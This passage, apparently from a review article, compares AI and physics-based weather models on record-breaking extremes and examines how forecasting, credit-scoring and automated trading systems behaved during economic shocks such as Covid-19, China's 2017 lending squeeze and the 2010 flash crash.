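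A rainfall model gave a more hopeful result on a different task. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a model trained without the 96 storm windows that had the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Given a storm's opening rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, the model generated storms beyond the range of its training data. However, forecasters need to find out whether a storm will be extreme, and the model was given that information.

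### Unprecedented rain in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The highest figure for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) estimate that a day with that much rain occurs there about once in 150 years. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast a peak above 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast forecast over 40 mm eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead, rising to 44 mm one day ahead.

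GraphCast and AIFS forecast far more rain for Dubai than the city had on record. Sun and colleagues argue that the models could do this because they had learned from similar storms of equal or greater strength in other regions. They call this translocation, as distinct from extrapolation. They also distinguish a regional gray swan, which has such counterparts elsewhere in the training data, from a global gray swan, which is stronger than any similar event in the data.

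To test whether GraphCast was extrapolating from weaker local storms, researchers trained it further on data that capped rain at 30 mm per 12 hours in every similar storm outside the Dubai area. They left Dubai's own history unchanged, so the cap should have made no difference if GraphCast was relying on local storms. Instead, its forecast for the 2024 storm fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

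The experiment shows that distant storms influence the forecast for Dubai, but it is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. The capped data still contain many powerful storms, which appear to produce no more than 30 mm of rain. A model that learned this false limit would apply it in Dubai too. Training from scratch without those storms, as in the cyclone study, would be a fairer test, but Sun and colleagues judged it too expensive.

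Among the strongest comparable rainstorms of 2020 to 2023 in the northern mid-latitudes, five brought about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, but GraphCast forecast peaks of only 30 to 60 mm five days ahead. The training data contained a similar storm with 126 mm, so these events were rare but not unprecedented. Part of the shortfall probably comes from smoothing, since neural networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail and heavy rain is often very local. Smoothing also explains much of FuXi's error in Dubai, where its forecast was much better one day ahead.

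ECMWF found that its physics-based model had also forecast the Dubai storm quite accurately, so the storm is not evidence that AI models outperform physics-based models in such a case.

### The case for physics-based models

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) carried out the first global comparison of how AI and conventional models forecast records in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. They measured forecast errors when these records occurred. HRES, a physics-based model, had smaller errors than the AI models for record heat, cold and wind. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, especially for heat.

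Zhang and colleagues' main analysis checked HRES against ECMWF's operational data and the AI models against ERA5, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026). This difference could have favoured either side, but HRES also outperformed the AI models in a second comparison that used the same data for all of them. Zhang and colleagues interpreted the results as a sign that AI models have a structural limit in extrapolating to unprecedented conditions.

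Researchers who replied in 2026 mostly accept the measurements but dispute this interpretation. The AI models in the comparison were deterministic, so their forecasts approximate an average over the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which can overshoot. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that when heat records occurred, HRES was above the average of the IFS ensemble more than 80 percent of the time and had a much smaller error. Both forecasts come from physics-based runs, so the ensemble average did worse because of the averaging, not a lack of physics.

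### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the occasions when an extreme occurred rewards false alarms. Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. Suppose that in 100 summer days the temperature reaches 40°C on 10 days and 30°C on the other 90, and that the old record was 35°C. One forecaster predicts 40°C every day and another predicts 30°C every day. A third, who has some skill, predicts 40°C on 12 days, 8 of which turn out to be record days, and 30°C on the rest. A fourth has the same information as the third but predicts 36.7°C on those 12 days, which is the average of the temperatures that follow.

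| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Outcome-weighted error | Threshold-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40°C every day | 90 | 0 | 67.5 |
| 30°C every day | 10 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 40°C on 12 days | 6 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 36.7°C on the same 12 days | 4.7 | 28.9 | 2.2 |

The outcome-weighted error is the average squared error on the 10 record days alone. The useless forecast of 40°C every day scores best on this measure because it excludes the 90 false alarms. The fourth forecaster scores worse than the third, although both have the same information and the fourth is more accurate over the summer.

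A threshold-weighted error covers every day but counts only what happens beyond a threshold *t*. For a forecast *x* and an outcome *y*, the version in the table is

(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊,

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. With *t* at 35°C, a correct forecast costs 0 on any day. Missing a record day costs 25 and a false alarm costs 75. This measure has a bias of its own, since it punishes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when forecast and outcome are equally far from the threshold. In the example it prefers never warning anyone to the skilled forecaster's 40°C. A city that opens cooling centres on the strength of a forecast would probably want the opposite weighting.

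### Misses and false alarms

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* applied both kinds of score to the same forecasts. Zhongwei Zhang, first author of the original comparison, also co-wrote this paper. The study compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, on records set on land in 2022. It started all the models from the same data and scored them against the same data. Under the outcome-weighted error, HRES generally came first for heat, cold and wind, as in the original comparison. Under the threshold-weighted error, it did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times.

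The error rates show why. For every 100 heat records that occurred, they work out as follows.

| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES predicted the most record-breaking events but also produced by far the most false alarms. For wind, the AI models missed more than 90 percent of records, while HRES missed 62 percent.

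Which model is better depends on how much harm each type of error does. For a user who takes these heat forecasts at face value, choosing HRES over Aurora avoids 26 misses and adds 88 false alarms, so HRES is better if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the ratio is about 2. These ratios are low enough that many users would be right to prefer HRES, the physics-based forecast, because a missed heatwave can kill people, while a false alarm may mean a day of extra staffing.

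Users could also correct the AI forecast before using it. If Aurora's forecasts run low, for example, they can issue a warning whenever a forecast comes close to the record. The study separated how informative each forecast was from how badly it was miscalibrated, and found that the models' forecasts were roughly equally informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather's somewhat less so. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration.

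Biegert and colleagues measured that information directly in an earlier analysis of 2020. For each model, they used the weather that had followed forecasts of a given size to turn each single forecast into a set of probabilities, requiring that a higher forecast imply a higher outcome. They then scored the probabilities with a threshold-weighted measure. GraphCast beat HRES for records of every variable tested, including rain, at every lead time from one to ten days.

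However, the researchers fitted the correction to the same year they used for scoring, so the scores are an upper limit on performance. In a smaller test with Pangu-Weather and HRES, they fitted the correction to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking mostly held for the most extreme 1 percent of values, but the gap between potential and actual performance generally grew as events became more extreme. The missing-data problem applies here too, because there are few past records to fit a correction to.

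### Probabilistic forecasts of heat

Wessel and colleagues avoided the correction by using models that produce probabilities themselves. They compared two Google models (WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast) with the IFS ensemble on land temperatures throughout 2022. They defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same grid cell, month and hour.

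Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for WeatherGen. The AI ensembles were slightly larger, with 64 and 56 members against 50 for IFS, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap. When a record heatwave reached London on 19 July 2022, every IFS member forecast too low a temperature even 12 hours ahead, while the AI models still gave the actual temperature a substantial probability.

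Judging forecasts only by the records they miss would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, since an ensemble that always includes absurdly high temperatures would never miss one. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none), calculated over all occasions. On this score, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS by 24 percent for records three days ahead. It was also well calibrated in the tail. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as it forecast, compared with 1.48 times for the IFS ensemble.

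The ensemble predicted records too rarely, while HRES, in the other study, predicted 50% more heat records than occurred. Both come from ECMWF's physics-based system, so physics-based models do not all make the same error on extremes, and a result for HRES may not hold for the ensemble.

Weather services rarely use a raw ensemble. A simple statistical correction, fitted to two earlier years, cut the share of records the IFS ensemble missed to between 9 and 16 percent, about the same as for the AI models. But the corrected probabilities implied more records than occurred, and the AI models still had clearly better Brier scores.

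The AI models' lead also depends on which data count as the truth, and each model did best against the data it had learned to reproduce. ECMWF's operational data contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Measured against ERA5, the two AI models lost most of their advantage, and the IFS gave better probabilities of records three days ahead. In 2020, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the IFS when measured against ERA5 but did worst against the operational data.

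Weather station measurements provide a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 still improved the Brier score for records by 10 percent at a lead time of three days and by 19 percent at three and a half days. But the AI ensembles entirely missed 50 to 52 percent of station records, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the IFS. Every model does worse against station data because a station measures one spot, while a model gives an average over a grid cell. The AI models' lead is much smaller here than the first comparison suggests, and a town preparing for record heat cannot rely on the ensemble to include it.

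*Beyond the record* also disputes the claim that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes. Still, all of Wessel and colleagues' results come from one year and one variable, temperature, which is easier to forecast than rain or cyclone winds because it varies smoothly from place to place. ECMWF has since raised the resolution of its ensemble.

### Cyclone tracks and cyclone winds

Tropical cyclones are a harder test, and results for a storm's position differ from results for its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) covers 178 cyclones of hurricane strength from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. Of the 41 storms in 2025 that enough forecasts detected, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than the IFS ensemble did for about 90 percent, or roughly 37. For the earlier years, the version of GenCast trained only on ERA5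 did so for 68 percent of 106 storms.

In 2025, however, both WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the IFS ensemble's average error stayed below 10 percent. The study selected storms that had formed, so it does not measure how often any model forecasts a cyclone that never forms, and part of the forecaster's dilemma remains.

The AI models may forecast winds that are too weak because they were trained on ERA5, which itself understates cyclone winds, rather than because strong cyclones are rare. The strength of the forecast storms stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data. The models may still have learned how cyclones behave, since they reproduced the relation between wind and pressure fairly well. Across storms, the rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.88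 in the reference data.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports that explanation. It describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a global model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as on atmospheric data, and reports better intensity forecasts than those of HAFS, a specialised regional physics model. The system has run live since June 2025. The results are the developers' own, and better forecasts of cyclones in general do not show that the model could forecast one stronger than any on record.

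Results for tracks are also less one-sided than the 90 percent figure suggests. Chalumeau and colleagues report that on another benchmark, TCBench, an American physics-based ensemble forecast tracks better than the AI ensembles tested, though the models and seasons were different. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Even a cyclone of ordinary strength can move in a way for which the model has hardly any examples.

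### Mild records and unseen events

The word "record" covers very different events. In the heat study, each threshold is the highest of about 1,170 past values (39 years of roughly 30 days each). Even in a stable climate, about one new value in 1,200 would exceed it, and warming makes such values more common. An unusually warm midnight in February counts as much as a deadly afternoon in July, and a value counts even if it beats the old maximum by only a tenth of a degree. The rain in Dubai, by contrast, was nearly twice the previous local maximum.

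Most heat records are also unprecedented only locally. Record heat in London may resemble an ordinary summer afternoon in Madrid. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) raises the same caution about global models in general. Good forecasts of hundreds of thousands of such records are therefore consistent with the failure on hidden cyclones. The forecasts show that models can transfer what they learned from one place to another, but the hidden cyclones had no counterpart anywhere in the training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on forecasting events of that kind.

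The claim that AI models do worse than physics-based models on record heat has lost much of its support. It rested on deterministic models and on a score that ignores false alarms, and newer probabilistic models generally do better on this kind of event. No comparable test of probabilistic models exists for record wind, and the weak cyclone winds in AI forecasts are a reason for caution. Evidence on global gray swans is still limited. The cyclone experiment suggests that at least one model fails badly, and nobody has repeated it with a current probabilistic model.

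Forecasters can combine AI and physics-based models. The 2026 review describes a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China in which Pangu-Weather's large-scale forecast drove a regional physics-based model. The combination gave useful forecasts 8.5 days ahead for rain above 400 mm, compared with 3 days when a physics-based global model supplied the large-scale conditions. The AI model predicted the broad circulation, which is seldom unprecedented, and the regional model calculated the rainfall.

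All of these studies compare machine forecasts with each other. Meteorologists adjust forecasts before a weather service issues them, but Wessel and colleagues left that step out of their test. When an AI model fails to forecast a record-breaking event well, the evidence so far favours using a corrected forecast or a physics-based model instead. It does not yet show how much a person would improve the forecast.

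## How demand, credit and trading systems behave in economic shocks

Economic shocks are harder to study than record weather because decision systems partly cause the events used to evaluate them. A shop that orders too little runs out of stock, and a fund that sells shares lowers their price. Most measurements of demand and credit systems come from the Covid-19 pandemic and a change in China's lending rules in November 2017.

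### From a wrong forecast to a wrong order

Kaminski (2021), in *The Limits of Analytics During Black Swan Events*, combined simulations with a case study of a global manufacturing company during the pandemic. In some cases demand could shift by more than 60 percent, and the forecast error then rose by 500 percent. Planning systems stopped working because the inventory models behind them no longer applied. These are extreme cases from a thesis centered on one company, so they are not an average for manufacturing.

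Companies use inventory models to set their safety stock based on the size of past forecast errors. Suppose a shop's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 packs. A safety stock of 33 packs then covers demand about 95 percent of the time. If the standard deviation rises to 120 packs, the same stock covers demand only about 61 percent of the time. In a rush, coverage would be even lower because nearly all forecasts are too low. According to W. P. Carey Magazine, American retailers kept just a few weeks' supply of toilet paper in their warehouses, based on years of steady data, and hoarding quickly used it up.

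The ordering rule can then make matters worse. In an invented example, a shop normally sells 100 packs of pasta a week. At the end of each week, a program moves its forecast halfway towards the latest sales. It then orders enough packs to bring the total in stock and on order to three times the forecast. Each order arrives at the start of the week after next. A rush triples demand for two weeks, and then customers eat what they have at home.

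| Week | Customers want | Shop sells | New forecast | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 125 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 83 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 61 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 47 |

In week 1 the shop ran out after 200 packs, so the program recorded sales of 200 when customers wanted 300. The forecast still rose by half. Because the rule multiplies the forecast by three and also replaces missing stock, the order rose to three and a half times its usual size. In week 2 the shop had only 100 packs to sell, and the forecast fell while demand was still triple its usual level. The large order arrived in week 3, when customers wanted 40 packs, and the shop then ordered nothing for two weeks.

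Orders to the supplier went from 100 to 350 and then to zero, swinging more widely than customer demand did. A supplier that forecasts from those orders will pass on an even wider swing, and this amplification is called the bullwhip effect. Once the rush had begun, no ordering rule could have filled the shelves in weeks 1 and 2, because deliveries take that long. A better forecast could have prevented the glut in week 3.

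Planning more often also limits this kind of damage. VCU News' *Short-term, agile planning proved to be best approach during pandemic* describes research on a company whose demand rose sharply in March 2020. Changing how often it planned and how far ahead it forecast did more to keep the business going than reconfiguring its resources.

### Retraining on shock data

The shop recorded sales of 200, 100, 40, 40 and 100 in weeks 1 to 5. A model retrained on these figures would estimate that demand halved in week 2, when it was actually three times its normal level.

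*Post-script* (Fildes, Kolassa and Ma, 2022), a review of retail forecasting after Covid-19, recommends that retailers first mark the records that are no guide to future demand. These include zero sales while a shop was closed or had sold out, and panic purchases just before the stock ran out. Other sales were genuine but unlikely to recur, such as those from promotions on olive oil and other staples, which had enormous effects early in the pandemic, probably because people were hoarding. Demand for face masks and hand sanitiser, by contrast, seemed likely to stay higher for years.

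One way to separate these effects is to add an indicator to the model, a variable *D* that equals 1 in the affected weeks and 0 otherwise:

sales = base + *b* · *D*.

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs a week but sold 250 in each of four panic weeks. The plain average over the year is about 112, which is 12 percent too high for an ordinary week. With the indicator *D*, the model estimates a base of 100 and a panic effect *b* of 150. To forecast next year, someone has to set *D* to 0 if they expect the rush to be over, or leave it at 1 if they expect sales to stay at the panic level.

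In the first months, sales data alone cannot show whether a change in demand will last. Fildes and colleagues also suggest methods that give recent sales more weight. These adjust sooner to a lasting change, but they also treat a temporary one as a trend.

Two studies of clothing retailers used crisis data in different ways. *Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context* first forecasts sales as if there were no pandemic, then corrects the forecast with a second model fitted to the forecasts and actual sales from the first few weeks of the crisis. The correction works only while later weeks resemble those first weeks. *Machine learning-based sales forecasting during crises*, on a Turkish retailer, trains one model on normal and crisis periods together, arguing that crisis data alone are too limited to show the usual sales patterns.

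Early in the pandemic, planners' judgement replaced model forecasts for many products. Fildes and colleagues warn in their review against dropping all the models too soon, because seasonal patterns may persist even when a shock changes the level of sales. They also found that in normal times, machine learning had become clearly better than older methods when retailers trained one model on many related products. However, in a forecasting competition on Walmart's sales, a leading entry beat simple exponential smoothing on only 58.5 percent of the series that each covered one product in one store. As of September 2021, the reviewers had found no published research on how Covid-19 affected forecasting at the level of a retailer, so they could not say which methods coped best.

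### Credit scores in a lending squeeze

The best evidence that learned models can do better than traditional ones in a shock comes from credit. Two studies compared the two types before and after November 2017, when China's central bank issued draft rules to curb shadow banking (lending outside the regular banks). Online lenders lost much of their funding. Borrowers who had counted on renewing their loans could not, and many small business owners defaulted.

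Both studies measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), examines personal loans from an unnamed Chinese company. The company built its score from decision trees, using credit card records and data from borrowers' phones and online shopping. The paper compares this score with logistic regressions, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), examines 1.8 million loans to small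 online sellers from MYbank, an online bank affiliated with Alibaba. It compares a scorecard, which adds up points for each of a borrower's characteristics, with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

| Method | Data | AUC, Gambacorta and colleagues | AUC, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Traditional | 0.594 | 0.72 |
| Traditional | Richer | 0.607 | 0.76 |
| Machine learning | Traditional | not tested | 0.80 |
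| Machine learning | Richer | 0.639 | 0.84 |

The two columns describe different borrowers, so comparisons are mainly meaningful within each column. In the MYbank data, the random forest beat the scorecard only after the researchers added information about the seller's business. With only financial and credit-history variables, it scored 0.67, below the scorecard's 0.70.

After the new rules, all three models in the BIS study became less accurate, but the machine-learning score lost the least accuracy. Before the rules, its accuracy was not statistically different from that of the regression that used the same 20 variables. The researchers suggest one possible reason, which they did not test: machine learning can better capture non-linear relations under stress. They also note that the company's staff drew on experience to choose variables and weights, so some of the score's advantage may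 come from people.

In the MYbank data, the gap between the random forest with richer data and the traditional scorecard grew from 0.11 to 0.14. Huang and colleagues report only the gaps for this period, so it is unclear whether the random forest itself got worse. They attribute its resilience partly to real-time data, since traditional data can easily go out of date.

### How far the credit results carry

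The two studies cover the same shock in the same country and share two authors, so they are not independent tests. One author of the IMF study was also an executive at the research institute of Ant Group, MYbank's parent company, though according to the paper, Ant did not influence the analysis.

The shock was also mild by the standards of a financial crisis. MYbank's share of bad loans rose from 1.23 to 1.30 percent. The default rate at the company in the BIS study rose more, by 3 percentage points at the end of December 2017, and returned to its old level within a year. Even so, the traditional models' median predicted default probability was about 24 percent for borrowers who defaulted just before the new rules and only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points lower for those who defaulted just after. The researchers found no significant change for the learned score.

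AUC also measures only whether a model ranks borrowers in the right order, so it does not show whether the predicted default probabilities are too low, which matters more in a deep recession. Suppose a lender earns 8 on each loan of 100 that is repaid and loses 60 on each default. It breaks even at a default probability of 8/68, or 11.8 percent, so it accepts everyone below that. If a shock then doubles every borrower's probability of default, the AUC does not fall because the ranking is still right. But a borrower with a predicted probability of 8 percent now has an actual probability of 16 percent, and lending to that borrower loses 2.88 on average. To avoid such losses, the lender would have to lower its limit to a predicted probability of 5.9 percent.

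The Chinese company made such a change after November 2017, when it raised the minimum score for a loan. This altered the decision rule but not the learned prediction. A decision system can therefore get through a shock if its model ranks borrowers well and someone adjusts the minimum score in time. Neither study measures how well the company adjusted the score.

### Credit models in the pandemic

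The pandemic was a different kind of shock because it took away people's incomes. *Bank transactions embeddings help to uncover current macroeconomics* (2021) gives the example of a borrower whom a model rated as good based on his application form. He defaulted because he lost his job in the pandemic, which no information about him in 2019 could have predicted.

In *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, Rau and Shuaib (2022) compared machine learning methods on loans between individuals from 2017 to 2021. Defaults were much harder to predict on short loans than on long ones, particularly during the pandemic. Repayments on a short loan take a larger share of the borrower's income, so a sudden loss of income does more damage. Total borrowing and the age of the account remained the most important predictors throughout. The old relationships appear to have held, alongside a new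 cause of default that the application data did not cover.

In a master's thesis, Sugandhita (2022) found that a mortgage default model was substantially less accurate on data from 2020. Adding measures of the wider economy helped only slightly.

These results show that learned models lost accuracy, but not that other methods would have done better. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) compared learned models with a traditional model based on credit ratings, using data from China for 2020 to 2022. The learned models were better at predicting credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow. However, the researchers trained the models on a rolling six-month window, so for most of those three years the training data already included the pandemic, and the result is weak evidence of how the models performed in its first weeks.

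*Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) uses data from an American platform where small businesses apply to online lenders. In March 2020 the supply of loans collapsed, although demand had doubled. Most lenders sharply reduced or stopped lending that month without waiting to see how their models would perform, probably because they feared that the models no longer fitted the economy. These lenders rely strictly on hard data, such as bank statements, whereas traditional lenders often also use impressions of borrowers gathered over years.

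The study is strong evidence that data-driven lending can disappear when businesses most need it. The evidence that the models were wrong is weaker, because nobody can observe whether the businesses that got no loan would have repaid one. Stopping lending was a cautious fallback for each lender, but businesses that could not borrow elsewhere were then more likely to fail.

Retraining raises the same difficulty in credit as in retail, except that government aid, rather than empty shelves, distorts the data. In March 2020, Sudjianto, Kosoff and Bridgers warned in *American Banker* that models trained in calm years would underestimate defaults. Large aid programmes soon complicated that prediction. A borrower who kept paying in 2020 may have been reliable or may have been relying on temporary support, and the payment record looks the same in both cases.

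*Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (2025) made pandemic data usable by giving the models age-period-cohort inputs, which separate the effect of a loan's age from the effects of the calendar date and of when the lender made the loan. With these inputs, the pandemic changed from the period in which the models ranked borrowers least accurately to the one in which they ranked them most accurately. This happened with both logistic regression and boosted trees, so adding the inputs mattered more than choosing between simple and complex models. However, lenders can make this correction only after the event, because in April 2020 none could yet estimate that month's effect on repayments.

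How often to retrain also depends on the type of model. *PDx* (2025), on digital lending, found that models built from many decision trees were best at identifying defaulters but needed frequent updates. Linear models and neural networks deteriorated more. Frequent updates help only if the newest repayment records are reliable, and in a shock they often aren't.

### How similar systems amplify a shock

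A lender's model can make wrong predictions during a shock that began elsewhere. In financial markets, trading systems can also create much of the shock themselves, because one fund's sale lowers the market price, and the lower price triggers another fund's rule to sell.

Suppose ten funds each have a rule to sell once the price has fallen by a certain amount, and each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. In one market, the funds' rules trigger sales at falls of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 percent. In another, every fund's rule triggers a sale at a fall of 6 percent.

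| Initial fall | Final fall, varied limits | Final fall, identical limits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 6% | 11% | 16% |

When all ten funds have identical limits, none of them sells after a fall of 5 percent, so the market looks calmer than one where the limits differ. After a fall of 6 percent, all ten sell at once. A regulator who compared the two markets only on ordinary days would prefer the one with identical limits, even though it is more dangerous.

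Firms can become alike without copying each other. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) point out that institutions tend to adopt the designs that have worked best and buy their data from the same few vendors. Regulation also gives them similar data requirements, and the high cost of building advanced systems pushes smaller banks towards the same suppliers. Danielsson and Uthemann call the result a risk monoculture, in which institutions that seem different share one view of risk and react to news in the same way.

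### A model of running or staying

Danielsson and Uthemann analyse this danger with a mathematical model of investors facing a shock. Each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. The financial system has a resilience θ, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ. Running pays 0. Staying costs *c* and brings in *b* if there is no crisis, so its expected payoff is

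*b* · P(no crisis) − *c*.

Each investor has only a slightly inaccurate reading of θ and has to guess what the others will do. At the tipping point, a standard result for such games is that an undecided investor treats every share of runners from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that the share stays below θ is then θ itself. Setting *b*θ − *c* to zero gives the threshold

θ* = *c*/*b*.

A system suffers a crisis if its resilience is below the threshold θ*, but not if it is above. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, θ* is 0.4.

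In the model, AI systems by assumption give investors more accurate readings. The greater accuracy leaves the threshold unchanged but makes investors' behaviour more uniform. The table shows the results for a threshold of 0.4 and reading errors spread evenly around zero.

| Resilience of the system | Share who run, errors up to 0.2 | Share who run, errors up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.5% | 0% |
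| 0.45 | 27.5% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 65% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 90% | 100% |

In the model, AI calms small shocks because accurate readings prevent pointless selling when the system is sound. When the system is weak, accurate readings lead investors who would have stayed by mistake to sell as well, which completes the sell-off in a large shock.

Speed does change the threshold. Let *μ* be the share of investors using AI, who always get their money out, and let *p* be the chance that a slower human investor succeeds. If everybody tries to run, only a share (1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ* actually gets out. The threshold becomes

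θ* = (*c*/*b*) · [(1 − *μ*)*p* + *μ*].

With *c*/*b* still at 0.4 and *p* at 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 with no AI investors, 0.3 when they make up half the market and 0.4 when they make up all of it. Systems with a resilience between 0.2 and 0.4 used to survive because many people could not sell in time, an accidental protection that faster trading removes.

If investors rely mostly on the same public signal, the model can have several stable outcomes at the same level of resilience. A run can then start just because each system predicts that the others will run, without any agreement between them.

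Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will lower day-to-day volatility and make extreme events worse. They extrapolate this from a model that assumes AI rationally maximises its payoff, and they did not test any AI system.

The calming effect shown in the table requires AI to read the state of the financial system accurately, but the researchers also argue that AI is least reliable in crises, because each crisis differs in its details from those in the data. They acknowledge in a note that AI's advantage in accuracy may not extend to unprecedented events. If it doesn't, the greater worry is that AI systems might misread a new shock in the same way and sell together when the financial system could have survived.

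Growing reliance on AI systems has been called a wrong-way risk, meaning that exposure is greatest when the danger is greatest. Institutions learn to trust AI on simple, repetitive tasks and then give it larger ones. If a system trained in calm times sets safety margins too low, investors take bigger positions, and the eventual losses are larger.

### August 2007 and May 2010

From 7 to 9 August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds, which use statistical models to choose shares to buy and sell, suffered heavy losses at the same time, while the overall stock market moved much less. Many of their positions recovered sharply on 10 August.

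The usual explanation is that one or more large funds had to raise cash quickly and sold holdings similar to those of many other funds. The sales caused losses at those funds, which cut their own positions to limit the damage and so caused further losses at the rest. This explanation fits the pattern of prices but is inferred, because funds do not publish their trades. The rebound suggests that the models' assessments of the shares may have been sound. A fund that sold on 9 August lost money mainly because others were selling too.

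In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell about 9 percent from their opening level and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Much of the fall and recovery happened within half an hour. According to the joint report of the American securities and futures regulators, a large investor had started an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

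High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, and because the selling program was set to sell 9 percent of that volume, it sold faster. The rule probably looked safe on an ordinary day, when high volume usually means there are many buyers. On 6 May, volume was high partly because traders were reacting to the program's own sales, so it was no longer a reliable sign of many buyers.

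The cause of the crash is still partly disputed, and American authorities later prosecuted a London trader whose fake orders they said had contributed to it. The feedback between programs is better established. Danielsson and Uthemann cite research showing that high-frequency traders contributed by withdrawing from the market at the same time. They also cite evidence that automated trading usually makes shares easier to trade in normal conditions, but high-frequency traders struggle when many assets move sharply together. These observations are consistent with the model's pattern of calm days and worse extremes.

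These events are only partial evidence about AI, because the selling program of 2010 followed a fixed rule and did not learn. A learning system might have stopped selling when prices collapsed, or it might have learned that selling ahead of slower programs was profitable.

### What trading halts can do

A trading halt stops all buying and selling for a set time. It interrupts feedback between trading programs and gives buyers time to notice that prices are low. During the flash crash, the Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading in the index futures for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise.

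However, a halt doesn't remove the reason for selling. In the example of ten identical funds, a pause after two sales leaves eight funds with their limits already passed. They will sell when trading resumes unless a buyer has raised the price or somebody has changed their rules. In March 2020, American exchanges halted all share trading on four days because prices had fallen by 7 percent. Investors were selling because of the pandemic, which a halt could not change. On 16 March the halt came almost as soon as the market opened, and the main index still ended the day about 12 percent lower.

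Related markets can also keep trading when one market halts. The five-second pause of 2010 applied to futures, while many individual shares kept falling and some briefly traded for a cent. Regulators later introduced limits for individual shares, but a program that cannot sell one asset may sell a similar one elsewhere.

Traders may also act before a halt they expect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a fall of 5 percent and a closure for the day after a fall of 7 percent. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Many observers blamed the narrow gap between the limits, because anyone still holding shares after the pause had a reason to sell before the closure.

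Danielsson and Uthemann think trading halts have contained the volatility caused by high-frequency trading, but argue that more capable AI systems could anticipate halts and trade around them across several markets. This is conjecture, although the Chinese episode suggests that people can do something similar without AI.

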